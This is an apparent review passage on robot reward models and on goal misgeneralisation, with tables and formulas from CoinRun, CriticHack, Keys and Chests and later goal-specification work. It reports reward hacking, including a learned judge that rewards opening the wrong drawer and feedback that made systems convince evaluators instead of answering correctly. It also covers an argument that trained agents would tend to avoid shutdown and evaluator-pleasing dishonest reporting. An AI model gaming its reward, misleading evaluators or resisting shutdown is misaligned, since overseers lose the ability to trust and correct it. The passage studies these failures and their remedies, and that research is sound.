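Lee and colleagues directly compared a learned judge with a human one. They trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to pull open a drawer, both in settings that the reward models had not seen in training. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained for reasoning about robots.

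| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped, but the robots it trained did somewhat worse than those trained by a person. The difference was five successes out of 20 on one task and two on the other, so its size is uncertain. In a similar experiment on another arm, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that training with *Robometer* raised success from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object.

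The person in Lee and colleagues' experiment only recorded whether the robot had followed the instruction, so the results show how well a model applies a standard that almost anyone would share. Somebody who wants the monkey set down gently, or facing the window, has to say so or judge the attempts themselves. A general judge may already recognize a backflip, which would save many of the 900 comparisons, but a person who wants an elegant one would still have to describe what they mean or judge the attempts.

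People can be stricter than learned reward models, even when judging by the same standards. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models overrated behaviour that human evaluators rejected because it was unsafe or only looked like the task.

### More successes, and more wrong drawers

A judge's errors can also grow during training without anyone noticing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before the extra training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer further instead. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points.

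| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer* | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| *Robometer* with edited images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

*Robometer* scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, although its success rate and its result on the usual accuracy test both looked good. In that test, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts in which little happened, and these are easy to recognise.

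Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward while staying close to its starting behaviour. If all attempts with outcome $o$ earn the same reward $r(o)$, the new probability of that outcome is

$$p_{\text{new}}(o) \propto p_{\text{old}}(o)\, e^{\,r(o)/\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose successes score 0.60, wrong-drawer failures 0.58 and all other failures 0.10, with $\lambda = 0.5$. If the outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, successes rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 24%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the judge ranks success first.

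Researchers can therefore look for the problem before training, by scoring the starting policy's attempts and checking which failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. In a second task, stacking a cube, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the share of wrong cubes stacked from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two.

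The last row of the table comes from their repair. Before *Robometer* scores an attempt, a program redraws the images to put back every object that the instruction doesn't name, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. This needs no new judgements, but it assumes that moving other objects never deserves credit, which could be wrong if a robot must move a box to reach the drawer.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, in 120 trials for each method. Before training in simulation, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. That rose to 24.2% after training with *Robometer*, compared with 10.0% with the simulator's measure and 10.8% with the edited images. All three kinds of training raised the success rate.

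### Unfamiliar instructions and harder tasks

A language-model judge can be accurate on familiar material and poor elsewhere. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller RoboReward model without the altered instructions and shortened videos. On RoboArena, which supplied the real failures in its training data, its average error was 0.80, practically the same as with the full training data (0.81). Across the whole benchmark, removing the altered examples raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45, which a test on RoboArena alone would not have shown.

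Learned rewards can also fail when a familiar task is described in unfamiliar words. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines vision-language judges that give contradictory rewards for the same behaviour when someone rephrases the instruction. The goal hasn't changed, so at least one of the rewards must be wrong. The paper also describes benchmarks for reward models that judge text, such as RewardBench 2, which cover accuracy, bias and how well the scores predict training results. An overall score doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as prompts become less familiar. To show that, researchers have to report results for familiar and unfamiliar prompts separately.

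*Robometer* also did less well on a collection of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, covering 16 tasks. Its ranking score was 0.44 without further training, and rose to 0.80 after Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on examples from the collection. A general vision-language model trained on the same examples scored only 0.10, so the broad robot training was a useful starting point even where it wasn't enough by itself.

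Longer tasks give a judge more chances to make mistakes. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave their real arm a two-stage task, the reward model also had to detect when the first stage was over. Success rose from 20% to 70% with *Robometer* but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, even though RoboReward had helped on the single-stage task. Zhang and colleagues point to memory as another difficulty. If a robot has to put several objects away, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first, so a judge that sees only a short clip can't determine how much of the task is done.

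Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 such judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some where the robot moved without achieving anything, broke a condition of the task or undid its own progress. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them, but their moment-by-moment scores, which an agent would train on, tracked how long the attempt had been running more closely than the state of the task. None of the 27 signalled when the camera had missed the decisive moment, whereas the people who judged clips in 2017 could press a key for "can't tell".

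## When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a reward model that scores every situation correctly. The reward changes the policy only during training, and only through the behaviour the agent shows there. After training, the policy normally acts on its observations alone. Suppose a coin is always in the same place during training. Going to the coin and going to that place earn the same reward, so the policy may learn to do either, and its behaviour will look the same until someone moves the coin.

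### Skill and aim

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Four things can happen in a level where someone has moved the coin:

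| | The aim carries over | The aim doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **The skill carries over** | The character gets past the obstacles and takes the coin | The character gets past the obstacles, ignores the coin and runs to the end |
| **The skill doesn't carry over** | The character heads for the coin but gets stuck on the way | The character heads for the end but gets stuck on the way |

Goal misgeneralisation is the case in which the agent skilfully runs past the coin. The two cases in which it loses its skill are hard to tell apart, because an agent stuck at the first obstacle gives little evidence of its goal. A wrong goal may therefore stay hidden until the agent becomes more capable.

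An agent that hacks its reward scores highly on the training reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on it in the new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a faulty reward, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

When the reward comes from people, it can be hard to tell whether the agent has misgeneralised or the feedback was wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people who compared its answers would have preferred a refusal, the model had misgeneralised. But their instructions put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice, in which case the feedback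 was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been noisy, and the paper leaves the question open.

### Agents and devices

To say that a program pursues the wrong goal is to assume that it pursues one at all. Langosco and colleagues check this by comparing two explanations of its behaviour, following earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. The behaviour may come from an *agent*, which chooses actions because they lead to a goal, or from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule regardless of where it leads. The two explanations give a stretch of behaviour $\tau$ these probabilities:

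$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

$R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and $d$ is a possible device. The weights $w$ say how plausible each one is before anyone has seen the behaviour, and $P(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $R$ would behave in this way. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ is larger than $P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then shows which goals are likely:

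$$P(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\; w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)$$

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for a 20-by-20 grid, where each square was a possible goal and a device could see only what kind of square lay ahead of it. A straight walk to the right would be poor evidence of a goal on this measure, because a quarter of the devices move right whenever the square ahead is empty, while any particular square is only one of several hundred possible goals. Routes that start in many places, turn corners and always end at the same square are much better evidence.

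In the table, a lower number means that the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | $-\log P_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log P_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets one memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

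The measure distinguished a lost aim from a lost skill, as intended. The test was easy, though, because the researchers produced the routes with simple rules rather than trained policies. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In their video games, they instead inferred the agents' goals from how the agents behaved when something changed.

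### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels with different obstacles, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. When the coin was somewhere else, they generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to move right, and the behaviour was consistent across training runs.

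A success rate can hide this failure, because a character that runs through each level will often touch the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an agent of this kind in *CoinRun* got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed.

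The agents improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and adding more of these levels helped further. In another game, the same kind of variety was less effective. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and later went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained it with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

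In a second maze, the goal had no fixed location for the agent to learn. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and in the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was on the way to the gem. This is misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, and training did not distinguish between these goals.

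In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. Each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because the chance to do so comes up more often than the reward.

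### The actor and the critic disagree

These agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has two parts. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The *actor*, or policy, learns to choose actions that lead to good results according to those estimates. If the actor always went where the critic's estimate was highest, researchers could learn its goal by examining the critic.

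Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. On 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic gave much higher values near the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, because the actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic valued.

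An agent trained on human judgements also has a reward model, which can generalise differently from both the actor and the critic. Checking the reward model and the critic in new situations therefore does not establish what the actor will do there.

### A bad guide and a needless question

The changes in those games were designed to expose a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also found a wrong goal in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often walked the correct route, so following it was an efficient way to learn the order.

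Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it competently, collected penalty after penalty, and did far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This did less harm, since doing nothing usually leads to a reward of about zero.

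The second example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a conversation in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher asked the right number of questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" Its written instructions were to answer once it had all the values, but the examples were also consistent with always asking a question before answering.

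People can correct a beginner's mistakes if they keep judging, as with the endless rally in Pong, but sometimes a correct reward arrives too late. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that never stopped learning earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting faster always earned it more points. Once it was competent, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it never recovered.

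### Many goals fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the set of goals that would explain an agent's training behaviour the *training-compatible goal set*. If $S_{\text{train}}$ contains the states that the agent visited in training and $\pi(s)$ is the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$, the set is

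$$G_T=\big\{\theta \;:\; \pi(s) \text{ has the highest expected return under } \theta \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\big\}$$

where $\theta$ is a reward for each state. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns from two of Alice's past bookings how to book flights. It scores a flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's score is $-\text{cost}-5\,\text{stops}-3\,\text{night}$, but the assistant has learned $\text{cost}-5\,\text{stops}+2\,\text{night}$. The first three flights below are from one of the past bookings, and the last two are an invented choice for the assistant.

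| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past booking: **the one Alice chose** | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past booking: rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past booking: rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cheap day flight | 5 | 0 | No | −5 | 5 |
| New choice: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both scores also fit Alice's other booking. Each time, she took the only non-stop flight, which shows that she dislikes stops but reveals very little about her preferences on cost or night flights. The assistant therefore books her the expensive night flight.

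More feedback of the same kind can't distinguish between two policies that act identically in every training situation, because both receive the same rewards. This is true even if the reward has none of the ambiguity that comparisons leave. Which policy the agent learns then depends on the network's structure, its random starting weights and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that give more frequent rewards.

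*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that reports on the weather from a set of measurements. Nobody measures the sunshine, so developers can't directly check the AI's answers about it. Even if all their feedback is correct, it fits both an honest system, which reports what it believes, and one that reports what the evaluators would mark as true. The two can give different answers when the evaluators would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong, and it leaves room for methods that also examine a system's internal workings.

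### Is the goal only a description?

One objection, which has some merit, is that a trained network contains weights, not goals, and that "move right" is only the researchers' description of its behaviour. Any behaviour maximises some reward, such as one given for exactly the actions the agent took. The mismatch between actor and critic also suggests that the CoinRun agent has no single internal goal.

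Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well in the given setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They also require that the system could do the intended task there after a little further tuning, because otherwise its failure would come from a lack of skill.

A description of an agent's goal is useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has seen yet. "Moves right" and "goes to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent until the wall became permeable, after which only "moves right" was correct. "Follows the partner" correctly predicted that the sphere-visiting agent would follow a bad guide. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on prediction, and tests how agents trained on one goal after another behave in new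 environments.

This reply works for modest predictions, but some arguments require the system to have an actual goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the training-compatible set. They then consider an agent that can shut down or carry on in a new situation. Suppose that carrying on would let it reach and keep revisiting any of nine states, and that it cares enough about the distant future. Under their assumptions, at least nine-tenths of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, because it can collect reward repeatedly from a state it revisits but only once from shutdown. The random pick is the most doubtful assumption. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, different training runs led to the same proxy, which suggests that training strongly favours some compatible goals over others.

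### More varied levels, and levels chosen by regret

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the intended goal and its alternatives require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many such situations an agent needs. They built three grid games similar to those of 2022 and varied the share of levels that distinguished the goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on random levels, a mouse learned to go to the cheese instead of the corner only when about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not hold for every game.

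The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents then collected coins throughout the level. They also trained agents in a grid where apples earned points and shields protected against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes met monsters almost all the time. In longer episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so they ate fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

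Designers can vary training situations only in ways they think of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book restaurants while arranging a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. Few designers would have included a pandemic in its training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that a program should look for the revealing levels. Suppose that one level in 100 has the cheese away from the corner, and that reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle for this mouse. But its regret, measured here over a whole level $\ell$ instead of a clip, is large where the cheese has moved:

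$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

Here $V(\pi;\ell)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$. The mouse's regret is 0 in 99 levels and 1 in the other. A program that picks levels with high regret will therefore show the mouse the moved cheese repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any mixture of the levels considered. This holds however rare the levels that reveal the wrong goal were in training.

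Existing methods only approximate this ideal. One stores the high-regret levels it has come across. A more advanced one, called ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of the underlying levels, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find it, whereas ordinary training failed. When a separate algorithm supplied the best possible score in each level, ACCEL also succeeded in all three games at every positive share of revealing levels tested. In a further test with no revealing levels among the underlying ones, ACCEL could still prevent the problem if its edits could create some.

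The best possible score is usually unknown, so the program estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. This estimate worked badly in Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to achieve a high score by chance when chests are rare. With it, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The method also requires a reliable reward in the levels that reveal the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had one because they wrote the rewards themselves. A reward model trained only on clips with the cheese in the corner might reward reaching the corner instead of the cheese, and the search would then measure no regret when the agent went there. People would therefore have to judge clips from some of the new levels too.

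### Asking for help

An agent could also stop and ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun with an agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level. Whenever the agent asked, an expert chose its next action. This expert was a second program trained on levels with moved coins. The researchers used 1,000 levels to compare ways of deciding when to ask.

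Letting the agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure of its next action improved its results, even when it asked rarely. But it made most of these requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used a detector for unusual images, which worked better. For the same number of requests, asking at random moments was clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty and about as good as the detector, probably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

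To see how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both far outperformed the other methods. The controller that received the screen image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other, which received only the original agent's internal features, asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

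The researchers infer that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since an agent can succeed without using everything in its input. If they are right, the agent can't detect that the coin is in an unusual place, and better rules for interpreting its uncertainty won't help. Training would have to make the network represent things that had no separate effect on its reward.

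### Two hypotheses and one question

Armstrong and colleagues took a different approach with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which looks for several rewards that fit the training data and uses unlabelled experience to find where they differ. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, recording the first 50 steps of each and receiving no reward information. ACE used this experience to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

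The agent can pursue the average of the two candidate reward models, which Armstrong and colleagues call the prudent policy. Alternatively, the program can show a person two pictures, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and ask which shows success. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward model instead of the game's score.

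| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The single answer added about 6 percentage points over the average of the candidates. Comparing ACE with ordinary training is harder because only the ACE agent had extra practice in levels with moved coins, so some of its lead could come from better skill there. But Armstrong and colleagues show it turning back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent keeps jumping against the end wall, so its aim had changed too. They give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, which makes it hard to judge how much more ACE could improve.

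ACE is proprietary, and the published results cover a single game in which one of the two candidates was the intended goal. A person who wanted a different goal, such as having the character avoid the monsters and leave the coin alone, could not have expressed it by choosing between the two pictures.

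## Giving a new goal to an agent already trained

A CoinRun agent that always runs to the end of the level can still jump over obstacles and get past monsters. Someone who wants it to avoid the monsters and leave the coin alone would like to keep those skills and replace only the goal.

The obvious way is to keep training the same network with the new reward. This needs no special preparation, but it changes the network that produced the old behaviour, and nobody chooses which parts of the old goal survive. A second way is to plan with a learned model of the environment, as Reddy and colleagues did in ReQueST. The environment model contains no goal, so a new reward model can replace the old one without retraining. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists such planners among the main approaches to unfamiliar tasks. However, their plans are only as good as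 the environment model, and the planner has to search for them while the agent acts. The third way is to train a policy that takes the goal as an input, so that a new goal needs only a new input, provided the input can express it.

### A second goal in the same maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, measures how further training affects an agent's old goal. The agent moves through mazes on 8-by-8 grids, each with random walls and one goal object, such as a red cross. It sees a picture of the maze, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The object can be any of three colours and four shapes, so there are 12 possible goals.

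Brown and Young trained 12 agents from scratch, each on a different goal, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red and black objects. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairings. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pairing.

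Training had not taught these agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young used three-quarters of each agent's pairings to give every object an Elo score, as in chess, then used the scores to predict the remaining pairings. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in an average of 89.73% of those pairings. The average covers 298 agents, including 190 more that trained on other combinations of goals and worthless extra objects. An agent's choices therefore mostly fit a single ranking, though not necessarily the one its trainer wanted.

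Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents. When a feature appeared only in the first goal, agents valued it much more than similar agents that had never trained on it.

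If the two goals shared a feature, training on the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross regardless of its shape, so the new training does little to teach it about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Agents usually earned less reward for a while after the goal changed, but some did not when the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

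A trainer watching the second stage would see the agent reliably reach red crosses and might conclude that it had learned the new goal. The trainer couldn't see that the agent still preferred diamonds, because these mazes contained none. Goal misgeneralisation is possible for the same reason, since an agent's behaviour in training can fit more than one goal. Here, though, the earlier training also helps determine which of those goals the agent ends up with.

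### Predicting the mixture of goals

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. They call the method *latent policy gradients*, because it simulates training on a few hidden (latent) variables instead of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for the rest.
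2. Give the object a value $V=\phi\cdot Sw$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during training, while the table $S$ says how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn the value into a probability $p=e^V/(1+e^V)$ that the agent reaches the object. With two objects, each has a probability proportional to $e^V$, and reaching neither counts as a third option with value 0.
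4. Simulate a stage of training by adjusting $w$ in 100 small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so a larger $\tau$ makes the simulated agent less reliable.
5. Start the next stage from the values of $w$ at the end of the previous one.

An outer program then adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ until the predicted choices match those of the real agents as closely as possible. These make up 57 numbers, which all the agents share.

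When the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated training stops changing $w$ once the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. This is enough to produce both persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero, and $\tau=0.5$. Training then continues until the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
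|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The second stage adds only the 1 still needed, split equally between red and cross. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds, so this simplified agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its latest training rewarded crosses and never diamonds. Swapping the two stages reverses the preference. The order of training also strongly affected the real agents when their two goals shared a feature.

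In the fitted model, features differ a lot in strength. A cross scores 8.9, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6, where a higher score means that training on the feature has more influence on later choices.

The next table shows how well the model predicted the agents' choices. The error is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

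| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so the first stage matters. Ignoring the order worsens them much less. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet describe its effects properly. The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairings, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

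The model also suggests that placing the old goal object in the new mazes, where it earns nothing, should weaken the old preference. When a second object is present during training, the simulated agent gains by valuing that object less, since going there uses up chances to reach the goal. A trainer can do this only if they know what the old goal was.

Brown and Young describe their setting as a toy one. They used a single network design, a single algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent only once. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of image networks. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but might not suit a backflip, where rotation is worth little without a landing. The rewards were always correct and involved no human judgement, so the experiments show what an agent does with a clear new goal,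 but not how errors in a learned reward would affect it.

### Policies that take the goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ receives a goal $g$, such as a position to reach, along with each observation. During training, the program keeps changing $g$ and rewards the agent for reaching the current goal. The user can later enter a position that was never used in training, and the new goal completely replaces the old one. But a target position can't specify a preference about the route, such as keeping off the flower bed on the way to the gate.

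*Successor features* allow goals that combine several concerns. Someone first chooses measurable features of what happens, such as coins collected and collisions. For each policy, the program then learns how much of each feature to expect from now on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. Neither $\phi$ nor $\psi^\pi$ depends on the goal. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) explains that for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, the expected return is $w^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. A new goal can therefore be specified by a new list of weights $w$.

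Suppose a delivery game has two stored policies. Policy A drives fast and policy B drives carefully.

| | Expected coins | Expected collisions | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A is better if only coins count, but B is better if each collision cancels out four coins. The program can switch to B without further training.

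Comparisons can supply the weights. Suppose a person prefers a clip with 2 coins and no collision to one with 5 coins and a collision. For them, a collision must then be worse than losing 3 coins. If they also prefer 5 coins and a collision to a clip in which nothing happens, it must be less bad than losing 5. A collision weight of −4 fits both answers. Two answers can narrow the weight this much because it is the only unknown, whereas even Hopper's small reward model had thousands of adjustable weights. A person who sometimes makes mistakes would have to answer more questions, and the program would fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula.

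The comparisons don't require real clips. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* draws sets of imaginary feature totals at random and asks a person which of two sets is better. It uses only pairs that differ in at most two features, which keeps each question simple, but the person compares numbers and never sees the behaviour that would produce them.

The agent can use different stored policies in different situations. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes *generalised policy improvement*, in which the agent scores each possible action under every stored policy and takes the one with the highest score. It could then drive fast on an empty road and carefully in traffic.

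### Learning the features as well

Few tasks come with a complete list of features. *Forward-backward representations* learn one from recorded behaviour without any rewards. They start from the *successor measure* $M(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the amount of time, discounted as usual, that the agent can expect to spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Two networks approximate it as a product:

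$$M(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

$F$ summarises where the agent is heading, $B$ summarises the state it may reach, and $\rho(s')$ is how common that state is in the data. The list of numbers $z$ is a code for the goal. The expected return is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, so

$$\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top\sum_{s'}\rho(s')B(s')r(s')$$

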